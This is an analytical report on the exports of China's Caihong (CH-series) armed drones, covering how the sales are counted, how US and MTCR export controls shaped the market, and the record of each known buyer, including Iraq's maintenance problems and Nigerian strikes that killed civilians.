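# Exports of China's Caihong (CH-series) armed drones to the Middle East, Africa and Asia

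## What are the Caihong drones, and how are their sales counted?

Caihong ("Rainbow"), or CH, is a family of Chinese military drones. The China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned space and defence group, makes them through a Beijing subsidiary, the China Academy of Aerospace Aerodynamics (CAAA). Aerospace Long-March International Trade (ALIT) markets CASC's weapons abroad. *Chinese drones hailed in global market as 'sharp' weapon against terrorism* (Zhao, 2025), an interview with a CAAA executive in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that CAAA started working on drones in 1999, when its engineers realised they could apply their knowledge of aerodynamics and missiles to unmanned aircraft. CAAA says it has sold drones to more than ten countries, and several of them have used the aircraft in war.

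The main export models are mostly medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, large reusable aircraft of the same general kind as the American Predator and Reaper. They can circle over an area for many hours and carry missiles or guided bombs. A crew on the ground controls them through a data link.

The CH series has a Chinese rival, the Wing Loong, built by the Chengdu Aircraft Industry Group, which is part of a different state company, the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC). News stories often group the two as "Chinese drones", which is a serious problem for sales figures because the Wing Loong sells more. *The Sky's the Limit* (Madhavan, 2025), a study for the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, attributes most of China's armed drone exports to the Wing Loong's first two versions. Even specialists confuse the two drones. The same study lists six Wing Loongs in Indonesia,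 whereas *States operating armed MALE drones*, a list kept by the British research and campaign group Drone Wars UK, has six CH-4s there. Several competing Chinese export agencies add to the confusion by advertising the same aircraft under different names, according to Teal Group, an American aerospace consultancy.

The CH-3 and CH-4 specifications below come from Madhavan. The CH-5's weight, payload and endurance are the approximate figures usually published. The export dates come from Drone Wars UK.

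| Model | Maximum take-off weight | Payload | Endurance | Weapons | Earliest known export |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH-3 | 640 kg | 80 kg | up to 12 hours | two AR-1 missiles | Nigeria, by January 2015; possibly Pakistan before that |
| CH-4 (armed CH-4B) | 1,330 kg | 345 kg; some sources give about 250 kg | up to 40 hours | AR-1 missiles, FT-series bombs | Iraq and Saudi Arabia, 2015 |
| CH-5 | about 3,300 kg | about 1,000 kg | up to 60 hours | air-to-surface missiles, laser-guided bombs | Iraq, reported in 2023, photographed in January 2026 |

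Sources probably disagree about the CH-4's payload because "payload" can mean the weapons alone or the weapons together with cameras and radar. Both figures are below the 500 kg at which the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier states, applies its tightest limits. The entry for Pakistan is tentative because analysts only suspect that the country built its first armed drone, the Burraq, under licence. The Burraq was reportedly based on the CH-3. Compiled specifications can be unreliable. Madhavan gives the CH-92 and the CH-95 the same 3,300 kg take-off weight and 800 kg payload, but describes the CH-92 as a short-range reconnaissance type. Those figures look much more like a CH-5's.

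At the airshow that opens in Zhuhai on 7 December 2026, CASC is showing the CH-9 (a turboprop development of the CH-5), the high-altitude CH-7, the low-cost CH-1B and CH-1C, the solar-powered CHT-7 and CHT-80, and the YH-1000 and YH-500V transports (Deng, 2026, *China's CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026*).

### Who keeps count

China publishes no usable official figures for its drone exports. Governments report their arms exports and imports to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms, but even when a government files a report, it may contain little detail. Türkiye's report for 2021, for example, lists three armed drones for Saudi Arabia, but Drone Wars UK could not tell from it which type they were. Outsiders therefore have to compile the record themselves, and two organisations compile most of it.

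The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) maintains a public database of arms deliveries since 1950. According to SIPRI's *Sources and methods*, its staff use only open sources, including trade magazines, newspapers, company press releases, budget papers, parliamentary records and blogs. They enter a deal once they have reliable information that a buyer has placed an order or deliveries have begun. Sources often disagree on dates, numbers and even weapon types, so the staff make cautious estimates and put doubtful figures in brackets, though totals calculated from those figures tend to omit the brackets.

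SIPRI counts drones with a loaded weight of at least 150 kg, armed or not, and classes one-way attack drones as missiles. The recipient must be a military, paramilitary or intelligence force, a rebel group or an international organisation. Aircraft that a customer builds under a manufacturing licence count as transfers, but technology transfers do not, so an exported assembly line would be counted only through the drones it produces. SIPRI also lists the number ordered separately from the number delivered, though many people who quote the database do not distinguish between them. Wezeman, Djokic and colleagues explain in *Global trends in arms transfers, 2019–23* that SIPRI replaces the whole data set every year, so two totals for the same years can differ if they were looked up at different times.

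SIPRI compares different kinds of weapons by converting deliveries into its own unit, the trend-indicator value. It bases the values on the known production costs of a core set of weapons, and rates other weapons against that set by size, performance, electronics and age. For example, an F-15 Advanced Eagle fighter is rated at 75 million units, so the six that the United States delivered to Qatar in 2025 came to 450 million. A second-hand weapon is rated at 40 per cent of the value of a new one. The values measure the military resources transferred, not the prices paid, so they cannot be used to work out a company's revenue.

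Drone Wars UK tracks only which states operate armed MALE drones, using press reports, satellite images, parade footage and official statements for each country. The entry for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which is typical, cites reports in March 2023 of a pending deal for nine CH-4s and video from that June of three of them at an airport in Kinshasa. The list had 48 states in March 2025, when Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) cautioned that secrecy might be hiding others. By November 2026 it had 54 entries. This approach is good for establishing which states have which type but poor for quantities, because each country appears once regardless of how many aircraft it owns, and many entries give no number.

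### The totals, and why they disagree

*Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2018* (Wezeman, Fleurant and colleagues, 2019) contains SIPRI's best-known figures. China delivered 10 armed drones to 2 countries in 2009–13 and 153 to 13 countries in 2014–18. The United States delivered three and then five in the same periods, all to the United Kingdom, which made China by far the largest exporter. Armed drones from all suppliers made up less than 0.4 per cent of the volume of world arms transfers in 2014–18. Even if China had supplied all of them, they would have made up less than 8 per cent of its arms exports in those years, based on the overall volumes in *Supplier developments, 2018* (Wezeman, Fleurant and colleagues).

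Ten and 153 add up to 163, the same number of "strike-capable" drones that CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data*, a Washington think tank's compilation of SIPRI figures, gives for 2008–18. CSIS's total for all Chinese drones in that period is 181, and the other 18 were presumably unarmed. IDSA's *China's Increasing Global Drone Footprint*, from a defence institute in New Delhi, reports 181 combat drones and 163 strike-capable ones as if they were different aircraft.

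Later figures are higher mainly because they include more recent sales. *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* (Einhorn, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that SIPRI had counted 220 drones to 16 countries in the decade to March 2021. By January 2023 the count was an estimated 282 combat drones to 17 countries, compared with 12 drones from the United States, according to an Al Jazeera report relayed by DT Next. The total clearly rose, but the difference between the two figures is not a reliable measure of annual sales, because the ten-year window moves and SIPRI revises its earlier data.

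Madhavan's table, also from SIPRI, gives a much higher total because it lists approximate quantities ordered. Its rows add up to 415 aircraft for 17 countries, plus an unknown number for Ethiopia, although she writes of "over 200" exported. Pakistan has the largest figure, 103. Madhavan mentions a 2011 order for 50 and a plan, which the Pakistan Air Force announced in 2018, to build 48 Wing Loong IIs jointly with AVIC. Drone Wars UK adds five CH-4s that arrived in 2021, which brings the sum to exactly 103. If the total was reached this way, nearly half of it comes from a joint-production plan that neither government has publicly mentioned since.

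Counting first-time buyers shows a decline in China's share. Nine of the eleven states that first acquired armed drones between 2013 and 2018 got them from China, but only three of the next eleven did, according to Drone Wars UK's *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022). Türkiye has since supplied twenty-four first-time operators. This is consistent with the rising totals, because countries that already had Chinese drones could keep buying more while newcomers went elsewhere. Wang Zhaokui, the CAAA executive in Zhao's interview, says that most of the academy's orders in the previous two years came from repeat customers.

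### What CAAA says it has sold

Only Wang's figures, from May 2025, cover the CH series alone. He says CAAA has exported more than 200 midsize and large combat drones to over ten countries, including more than 100 CH-4s. His total is close to SIPRI's 220 only by coincidence, because SIPRI counted all Chinese makers over about ten years, whereas Wang counted one maker since its first foreign delivery in 2003. That delivery was probably an unarmed aircraft, since SIPRI records only ten Chinese armed drones abroad as late as 2009–13. Wang also does not define "midsize", so his total may include types that SIPRI would not class as armed.

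The CH aircraft can be roughly separated from SIPRI's totals by subtracting the countries where Drone Wars UK finds only Wing Loongs among the Chinese drones in service. The largest of these buyers are the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, which by CSIS's shares received almost 38 per cent of all Chinese drones through 2018. They account for 92 of the 415 drones in Madhavan's table of orders, and Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan account for another eight. Subtracting these and Pakistan's 48 unconfirmed Wing Loongs leaves 267. That remainder includes Saudi Arabia's 85, an unknown but probably large part of which are also Wing Loongs. Wang's total of more than 200 CH deliveries is therefore only just possible, especially as the 267 are orders and some may not have been delivered. Either SIPRI has missed many CH aircraft, which is quite likely with secretive buyers, or Wang's total includes drones that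 SIPRI does not count as armed.

Coming from the other direction, the CH-4s to which Drone Wars UK attaches a number are few:

| Country | CH-4s |
|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 3 seen, 9 in the reported deal |
| Indonesia | 6 |
| Iraq | 4 to 8 |
| Jordan | 6 |
| Pakistan | 5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2 |

That makes between 26 and 36 aircraft, about a third of what Wang says CAAA has delivered. Some of the gap is easy to explain, since Algeria has an unknown number of CH-4s, the Congolese took more in 2024, and repeat orders are seldom reported. Madhavan's table also lists 20 Chinese drones on order for Iraq, far more than the first batch that Drone Wars UK describes. The claim of 100 may well be true, but there is public evidence for only a minority of the individual aircraft.

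Wang also says the drones have earned China about $2 billion, which works out to $10 million each for 200 aircraft. Madhavan cites estimates of $1–2 million for a CH-4. Both figures can be right if the revenue includes ground stations, missiles, spare parts, training and the two foreign assembly lines that CAAA says it has delivered, but Wang gives no breakdown.

Wang's last figure is a hit rate of 98.2 per cent, from more than 2,000 munitions fired in nearly 12,000 sorties. If the numbers are right, the aircraft fired about one weapon for every six flights and spent most of their time on surveillance. The hit rate is hard to use because Wang does not define a hit. A missile that strikes where the operator aimed it would ordinarily count as one, regardless of who was there. The rate also leaves out aircraft that crashed before they could fire.

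## How did US limits on armed drone exports open the market?

In the 2010s the United States made the most capable armed drones in the world and sold them to hardly anyone. The usual explanation for China's success starts there:

1. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), member states are supposed to refuse almost all exports of large drones.
2. The United States is a member and applied the rule strictly to its armed Predators and Reapers.
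3. China is not a member, so it was free to sell.
4. Countries that could not get American drones bought Chinese ones.

Much of this is true, especially for American partners in the Middle East, but it overstates the MTCR's importance. The CH-4 is too small to fall into the regime's most restricted class, and Türkiye, which has since overtaken China as an exporter, is a member.

### What the MTCR restricts

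The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and members later extended it to delivery systems for chemical and biological weapons. It now has 35 members. The MTCR describes itself as an informal political understanding, not a treaty. Members apply a common list of controlled items through their own national laws, and no one verifies that they do.

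Category I of the list covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, as well as their major subsystems and production facilities. Members should treat any request for these with a "strong presumption of denial", whatever the buyer's purpose, and approve it only on rare occasions. The guidelines prohibit outright only the export of production facilities. Category II covers less sensitive components and any complete drone with a range of at least 300 km, however little it carries. A member has to license these exports and consider the proliferation risk, but does not have to presume denial.

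Crewed aircraft are exempt, even though a fighter easily exceeds both limits. Horowitz (2017), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, traces the difference to the drones of the 1980s. Most were one-way targets for testing missiles or scouts with a very short range, so it made sense to group them with cruise missiles. A Reaper is much more like a crewed aircraft, because it flies for many hours, fires its weapons and returns. The old rule still applied to it, and by 2017 the United States could sell a NATO ally an F-35 fighter more easily than an unarmed Reaper.

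China agreed in 1992 to follow the MTCR guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). But the MTCR does not list China as one of its four formal adherents, and China does not take part when members tell each other which sales they have refused.

### Who asked Washington first

Jordan is the clearest case. The Mitchell Institute (2020), an American air-power think tank that campaigns for looser export rules, reports that Jordan asked for US drones for years and that Washington repeatedly refused. Duncan Hunter, a Republican congressman, warned President Obama in a letter that a Jordanian purchase of Chinese drones would open a new market for China and make it harder for Jordanian and American forces to work together. Jordan acquired six CH-4Bs in 2016 and displayed its Chinese aircraft at an arms fair in Amman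 in 2018.

Horowitz and Joshua Schwartz, writing for Good Authority in 2018, add Iraq and the United Arab Emirates. The Obama administration denied all three countries armed or advanced unarmed drones, and all three then bought armed drones from China. Saudi Arabia also failed to get large American drones, according to Kimball's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (2020).

These accounts give few dates, and the UAE may have chosen a Chinese drone before some of the American refusals rather than because of them. Herlevi (2023), a China specialist who testified to a US congressional commission, dates the UAE's agreement to buy the Wing Loong to 2011, four years before the first delivery.

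The Trump administration eventually agreed in 2020 to sell the UAE armed Reapers, but the Biden administration paused the sale on taking office. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the deal then stalled for years because of a larger dispute over the F-35. The missile rules had little to do with this delay, since the Trump administration had already found a way around them. In the meantime the UAE bought Turkish drones. Turkish sources told Reuters in September 2022 that 20 Bayraktar TB2s had arrived, and Türkiye confirmed in January 2025 that it had delivered at least two of the larger Akinci.

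### Eighteen new owners

*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) provides the best statistical evidence, using data from 1994 to 2019 to examine what makes countries pursue armed drones and what makes them succeed in getting them. Countries facing security threats such as terrorism were more likely to pursue the aircraft, and so were countries seeking status. Democracies and non-democracies did not differ significantly between 1994 and 2010, but between 2011 and 2019 non-democracies became significantly more likely both to pursue armed drones and to obtain them. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann attribute the change to China's entry into the market, which made supply much easier for non-democracies than for democracies.

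*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, a 2020 Foreign Affairs article, reports that only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019, and 11 of those bought from China. Nine of the 11 were non-democracies in the year they first acquired the drones, according to the full text, which Al Majalla republished. Over the whole period, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire them.

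The United States exported armed drones only to France in those years. That count must cover only new customers, because SIPRI also records American deliveries to the United Kingdom. France is a marginal case, because it had flown its Reapers unarmed since 2014 and began arming them only in late 2019.

These numbers are good evidence of who supplied whom, but weaker evidence of the effect of American policy, because they don't show what China's 11 customers would have done if Washington had been willing to sell. China also had its own reasons to enter the market. In *China's Drone Diplomacy*, Fiala points to an industrial strategy that emphasised unmanned aircraft and helped state-owned firms find a niche abroad.

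Horowitz and his co-authors argue that American restrictions put democratic allies at a disadvantage. That was probably true of some, but part of the gap between democracies and non-democracies in acquiring armed drones came from weaker demand, as several democracies were slow to seek them. Washington approved armed Reapers for Italy in 2015, but budget problems and political opposition in Italy helped delay them until late 2023. The Dutch parliament voted to arm its Reapers only after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Germany argued about the ethics of armed drones for years before ordering some in 2022.

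### What the missile rules do not explain

Because the CH-4's payload is below the Category I limit, an American company could have offered a similar aircraft as a Category II export, which would have needed a licence but faced no presumption of denial. Israel Aerospace Industries did something similar with its Heron TP. The export version has a stated payload of 450 kg, while Israel's own version is in Category I. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, also has a smaller export model, the Predator XP, which the UAE flies unarmed. The US government's reluctance to supply weapons, which was a matter of national policy, therefore mattered as well as the size of the aircraft.

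The CH-5, by contrast, can carry twice the Category I limit if its published payload is right, so an MTCR member should normally refuse to export it. The Congressional Research Service notes press and expert reports that China exports Category I systems despite its 1992 pledge. But Iraq's CH-5 purchase became public only in 2023, long after China had established itself as an armed drone exporter, so the large models cannot account for the boom.

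Price is a simpler explanation for many buyers. Herlevi calls affordability the most important determinant of Chinese arms sales. A Reaper costs around $30 million, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, compared with the estimates of $1–2 million for a CH-4. The gap is also large for complete packages. CAAA's claimed revenue works out to about $10 million per drone. Croatia's contract for six Turkish TB2s, with weapons, maintenance and training, was worth about $95 million, or $16 million each. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (2025), the Pentagon office that handles foreign sales, put Qatar's package of eight MQ-9Bs, a newer version of the Reaper, at $1.96 billion, or $245 million each, including hundreds of bombs and missiles. The packages are too different for a precise comparison, but Nigeria or the Democratic Republic of the Congo would have struggled to pay for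 the American one even with US permission to buy it. Price explains much less about purchases by Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

American drones also came with conditions. Under the 2015 US policy, a buyer had to promise to follow international law and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against its own population. Even France at one point needed American permission to deploy its Reapers. If a buyer breaks the terms, Washington can cut off spare parts and ammunition. Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese general, has said China has an advantage because it does not "make demands over other governments' status and internal policies". The lack of such demands would appeal to a government fighting rebels at home.

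Some of China's customers would not have bought from the United States anyway. Horowitz lists Myanmar and Turkmenistan among the ten countries that had reportedly bought armed drones from China by 2017. The United States has long barred arms sales to Myanmar, and moving the Reaper from one MTCR category to another would not have changed that. The usual explanation, that US limits sent buyers to China, works best for Jordan and Iraq, which were close enough to Washington to expect approval.

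### Türkiye overtakes China

Türkiye joined the MTCR in 1997, but membership has not held back its drone exports. Its best seller, the TB2, is a light aircraft well below the Category I limit. The Akinci has a published payload of more than 1,000 kg, but Türkiye has still delivered it to countries including Mali, Burkina Faso and Somalia. Each member applies the guidelines at its own discretion, so the exporting government decides how strictly to follow the presumption of denial.

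The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, shows Chinese drone sales peaking in 2014 and Türkiye as the largest supplier by 2021. Between 2018 and September 2023, China, Türkiye and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Türkiye made 65 per cent of them, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent. CNAS counts deals rather than aircraft, so these shares are not comparable with SIPRI's totals.

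The wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine gave the TB2 good publicity, and Türkiye delivered quickly. Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June 2020 and was using them in combat that autumn, so soon that Turkish contractors may have been flying them. Türkiye supplied 24 countries with their first armed drones after the start of 2021, and Drone Wars UK counts eight existing operators that also bought Turkish drones. Among those eight, Pakistan, Nigeria and Indonesia already had Chinese drones. In Africa, CNAS records about two drone transfers a year from all suppliers before 2020 and nearly 13 a year afterwards, many of them TB2s.

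China therefore lost its lead to a country inside the regime while the United States was loosening its own rules. The US limits had left room for another supplier, but that supplier did not have to be China.

### How Washington loosened its rules

The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Export Policy for Military Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015) announced the Obama administration's policy that February. The administration meant the policy to make exports easier and to set conditions on use, but very few sales followed.

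In April 2018 the Trump administration replaced the existing US drone export policy. The new policy let manufacturers sell some drones directly to foreign governments instead of going through the slower government-run process. It also classed drones that carried a laser for marking targets, but no weapons, as unarmed. The United States was also trying to change the MTCR itself, and in March 2018 it proposed that members treat some slower drones as Category II without changing the classification of cruise missiles. The regime works by consensus, and members did not reach agreement despite several rounds of revisions.

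On 24 July 2020 the United States moved unilaterally to treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II. The change covered the Predator, the Reaper and the unarmed Global Hawk. The Biden administration kept this policy and in January 2025 allowed more flexibility on Category I exports, but not on production facilities, according to *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* (Dent and Rumley, 2025).

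The change of 15 September 2025 went further. The State Department now reviews drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft, case by case under its general arms-transfer policy. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Stone and Catchpole, 2025) compares the new treatment to that of an F-16. A US official told Reuters that the aim was to stop "ceding that space to Turkey and China" (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*).

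A Commerce Department rule of August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), also eased export controls, but mostly for small civilian drones. The law firm Steptoe explains that companies can now send drones with less than three hours' endurance and less than 300 km of range to most countries without a licence. The previous endurance limit was 30 minutes. Stricter controls remain on longer-range drones, drones designed for military use and drones with certain sensitive cameras or navigation equipment. Sales to military users can still require a licence. The rule does not apply to the Reaper, whose export the State Department controls.

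### The argument over loosening

Supporters of looser rules say the old ones did not stop armed drones from spreading and only changed who sold them. Horowitz also argues that including drones weakens the MTCR, because every Chinese sale makes the regime look ineffective at its real job of controlling missiles. The Mitchell Institute adds a military argument, citing an American drone operator's account of taking over the pursuit of a truck from an ally whose drone could not share data with a US Reaper. The ally had to read out coordinates over the phone, and the Americans could not find the truck in city traffic.

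Arms-control advocates worry more about the precedent. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could make it easier to justify relaxing them for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. This seems a stronger objection than the older fear that buyers would convert drones into cruise missiles, which RAND played down in reports in 2014 and 2018. Senator Bob Menendez objected that the 2020 change would put deadly weapons in the hands of human rights abusers. Supporters reply that American conditions would at least give Washington some influence over how the drones are used. But American-made fighters also came with conditions, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE used them to bomb civilian targets in Yemen.

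Loosening US export limits could add American drones to the market without displacing Chinese and Turkish ones. *Kill Empowerment*, published by E-International Relations, makes this argument, though it accepts that the MTCR helped China enter the market. Horowitz and his co-authors also expected faster proliferation. Dent and Rumley, both former Pentagon officials, support the 2025 change but want it paired with new nonproliferation standards and close oversight.

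Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, predicted in 2020 that the new policy would not help the United States win markets that China and Israel already dominated. So far she has been mostly right. Recent orders for large American drones have come from Germany, Italy and Denmark, and a South Korean company has agreed to produce one jointly. The older rules had not prevented Category I sales to close allies, so these deals are weak evidence that loosening the rules increased sales. Taiwan received the first two of its four MQ-9Bs in mid-2026, apparently unarmed.

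Washington approved Qatar's purchase of eight drones in March 2025, six months before it began treating drone exports like fighter jet exports. Army Recognition reports that Qatar has since signed the contract, and that the UAE is pursuing 18 drones in a deal no longer tied to the F-35. Saudi Arabia has asked for more than 100. In November 2026, Drone Wars UK reported that the UAE was still pressing Washington for the drones that the Trump administration had approved in 2020.

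## Who bought Caihong drones, and how did they perform?

According to public sources, ten countries have bought Caihong drones: Saudi Arabia, Serbia and the eight in the table below. Serbia, the only known European customer, revealed in 2020 that it had received six armed CH-92s. CAAA says it has sold to more than ten countries, so this list is probably missing at least one buyer.

| Buyer | Model and number | Delivered | Known use | Evidence |
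|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 20 CH-4Bs, at least 3 CH-5s | CH-4Bs from January 2015, first CH-5 by April 2024 | surveillance, strikes on ISIS | strong |
| Jordan | 6 CH-4Bs | 2016 | none reported | good for the purchase, weak for what followed |
| Algeria | CH-3s and CH-4s, numbers unknown | unknown | parades, training flights | good for the types |
| Nigeria | CH-3As, number unknown | by January 2015 | surveillance, strikes on Boko Haram | good in general, weak for individual strikes |
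| Democratic Republic of the Congo | CH-4s, at least 3 and probably 9 | from mid-2023 | probably strikes on M23 rebels | good for delivery, weak for individual strikes |
| Pakistan | 5 CH-4s | January 2021 | based near the Indian border | strong for delivery |
| Indonesia | 6 CH-4s | in service in 2021 | none in combat | fair, as sources disagree on type and number |
| Myanmar | CH-3s, perhaps 12 | reportedly by 2017 | flights over protests in 2021 | weak |

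The evidence is best for Iraq because the US-led coalition against the Islamic State (ISIS) advised Iraqi forces and reported regularly on the condition of their aircraft. For most other buyers there are only photographs and press reports, which can show that a country has the drones but seldom show how well they work.

### Iraq

Iraq probably received 20 CH-4s, more than the four to eight that Drone Wars UK says arrived at the start of 2015. *Iraqi Army Aviation*, a page from the Dutch aviation magazine Scramble, reports that at least 12 arrived from 23 January 2015. Janes, a defence intelligence publisher, cites a coalition report from early 2021 that Iraq had acquired 20 and that eight had since crashed. That would leave 12, the number the coalition gave at the end of 2021.

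The Iraqi Defence Ministry unveiled the drones in October 2015. Popular Science's *Iraq's New Chinese Armed Drone Draws First Blood* dates the first documented strike to 6 December, when a CH-4 attacked an ISIS artillery position during the battle for Ramadi. *The Drone Dealer* (Binder, 2021) describes a ministry video in which a man who appeared to be a Chinese adviser looked over the shoulders of senior Iraqi officers. Iraq may therefore have had on-site help from the manufacturer in those early months.

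A month after the Ramadi strike, an Iraqi drone killed nine fighters from Jund al-Imam, a pro-government Shia militia, near Tikrit. Drone Wars UK dates this to January 2017, but DW's *Iraqi drone kills anti-IS fighters by mistake* (2016) reported it on 10 January 2016. Neither source identifies the type of drone, but it was very probably a CH-4, because Drone Wars UK records no other armed drone in Iraqi service at the time. A spokesman for the militias blamed mistaken coordinates and, according to RFE/RL, said the drone fired one missile and then two more seven minutes later. That was long enough for someone to notice the mistake, which suggests poor communication between the militia and the drone's crew more than a fault in the weapon.

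In another video, released in February 2018, the ministry claimed at least 260 air strikes on ISIS with a success rate of nearly 100 per cent, according to The National Interest's *China's Drones Are Taking on ISIS (And Here's Why America Should Worry)* (2018). That success rate, like CAAA's claimed hit rate, may well include the Tikrit strike as a success.

By mid-2019, maintenance problems had left only one of Iraq's more than 10 CH-4s fully mission capable, according to the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Inherent Resolve* (2019), a quarterly US report to Congress. The drones last flew in September 2019. In early 2021 they were still waiting for parts from China, and at the end of that year *Operation Inherent Resolve* listed all 12 as unable to perform missions.

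The Iraqi defence minister, Juma Enad Saadoun, gave a different explanation when the first CH-4 returned to service in August 2022. He said Iraq had put the drones in storage in 2017 because of their age, according to Binnie's *Iraq returns CH-4 UAV to service*. This is hard to believe, because they had been in Iraq for less than three years by then and, according to the coalition, flew until September 2019. Saadoun also said Iraq had signed a contract with the manufacturer in 2021 and that the work had begun only about a month before his visit. If a month was enough to get a drone flying again after three years on the ground, the main problem was probably a lack of parts and technicians.

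Photographs of what looked like CH-4 wreckage near the drones' base at Balad appeared later the same month. The remaining aircraft flew little. Binnie's *Iraq increasing airborne ISR capacity* reports that the CH-4s flew 37 hours in January 2023 and 86 in February, more than half of the surveillance hours flown by Iraq's fixed-wing aircraft that month. But 86 hours is little more than two flights at the CH-4's advertised maximum endurance. Iraq did not use the drones for any strikes on ISIS in the first quarter of 2023. The War Zone's *Iraq's F-16 Fleet Surges In Importance* reports, based on the US figures, that Iraq's American F-16 fighters were its most reliable aircraft for such strikes.

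Iraq nevertheless bought the larger CH-5. The first sign was a September 2023 photograph of a closing ceremony for CH-5 training. A second photograph purportedly showed a graduate's certificate with stamps from the Iraqi military attaché's office in China and two Chinese companies, according to Binnie (2024). One company was Poly Technologies, a state arms trader, which suggests ALIT may not have handled this sale. Iraq displayed a CH-5 with weapons in April 2024.

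Binnie's *Iraq deploys CH-5 UAVs to Ain al-Asad* describes three CH-5s shown in a ministry video of 9 February 2026, a few weeks after the coalition left that base in western Iraq. One carried missiles on four pylons. Iraqi forces then test-fired the drone's weapons at a nearby range, and the ministry claimed "high precision". The manufacturer claims a payload of 1,200 kg, according to Asian Military Review's *China allegedly snags first international customer for CH-5 UAV*. Shafaq News' *Iraq tests Chinese strike drone at Ain Al-Asad after Coalition exit* (2026) gives a payload of around three tons, which is nearly the take-off weight of the whole aircraft.

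Iraq's first reported combat strike with the CH-5 came on 14 May 2026, against a suspected ISIS hideout south of Kirkuk. Iraq's Joint Operations Command said the strike killed one ISIS member and destroyed the hideout, according to Shafaq News' *Iraqi forces target ISIS sites using CH-5 drone for first time* (2026). Iraq's own account of a single strike is too little to judge the CH-5 by.

The coalition's departure helps explain why Iraq wanted another large drone despite its poor experience with the CH-4. In the last three months of 2021, coalition aircraft gave the Iraqis about 2,700 hours of surveillance to help them find targets. Iraq's own fixed-wing aircraft, including the CH-4s, managed 477 hours in the first three months of 2023. An Iraqi F-16 strike in February 2023 was only the fourth that Iraq had carried out entirely without coalition support. Once the Americans had gone, Iraq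 would most need a drone that could stay up for a day or more.

### Jordan, Algeria and possibly Egypt

Jordan seems to have been the least satisfied customer. It was reportedly unhappy with how its six CH-4Bs performed and put them up for sale. The War Zone's 2019 article *Only One Of Iraq's Chinese CH-4B Drones Is Mission Capable* also mentions reports of discontent among other operators. Some press reports said a militia fighting in Libya had bought the Jordanian aircraft, but later ones said they were still for sale. Drone Wars UK now describes their status as unclear and cites reports that Jordan has withdrawn them from service. These accounts are vague about what was wrong, so Jordan's complaint may have been about the aircraft, the cameras or the support.

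Algeria has shown both CH-3s and CH-4s at military parades. Several of the CH-4s have crashed, apparently during tests or training, and there is no public record of either type in combat. *Wings Along the BRI*, an LSE study by Alden, Krol and colleagues, counts ten Chinese drones in Algeria but doesn't say how many are Caihongs. Satellite images from May 2023 show that Algeria has since acquired the Wing Loong II, another Chinese drone.

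It is unclear whether Egypt has CH-4s. Some press reports say it does, but Drone Wars UK lists only Wing Loongs among the Chinese drones in Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. Wong's *Winning streak*, an article for Janes, names both countries among the users of four Chinese models, two from each maker, but does not say who has which, so it does not show that Egypt has CH-4s. The published totals do not settle the question, because the SIPRI shares that CSIS gives and the LSE study's 60 drones for Egypt combine all Chinese makers. Until better evidence appears, it is safer to treat Egypt and the UAE as Wing Loong customers only. The same uncertainty applies to Sudan and Turkmenistan, which have ten and four Chinese drones in the LSE study.

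### Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo

Nigeria's purchase became public in January 2015, when photographs of a crashed CH-3A appeared on social media. Since late 2017 the Nigerian Air Force has regularly used CH-3As for surveillance and for strikes on the jihadist group Boko Haram. The number of CH-3As is uncertain, and the LSE study lists only five Chinese drones of any type for Nigeria.

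Nigerian drones have killed many civilians. Drone Wars UK lists three strikes:

- In January 2023 a strike killed 39 civilians, according to Human Rights Watch. The Nigerian armed forces confirmed to the organisation that they had carried it out.
- In December 2023 a strike on a religious festival killed at least 85 civilians. The armed forces admitted responsibility and the president ordered an investigation.
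- In April 2026 a strike near the abandoned village of Jilli, in Yobe state, killed at least 100 civilians, according to local and human rights organisations. The air force confirmed the attack but described the target as a "terrorist enclave".

None of these three cases can be attributed to a Caihong drone on the available evidence. Drone Wars UK does not name the type of drone in any of them. Nigeria had received two Wing Loong IIs by November 2020, and Turkish TB2s with Nigerian markings were at the factory by September 2022. The CH-3A could have been responsible in each case, but so could at least one other aircraft.

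The Congolese government bought its CH-4s, reportedly nine, soon after the UN relaxed its arms embargo on the country in December 2022. After the first three appeared in Kinshasa, the trade publication Military Africa expected the other six by the end of 2023. Reports in May 2024 described a further delivery, which may have been a second order or the rest of the original nine arriving late.

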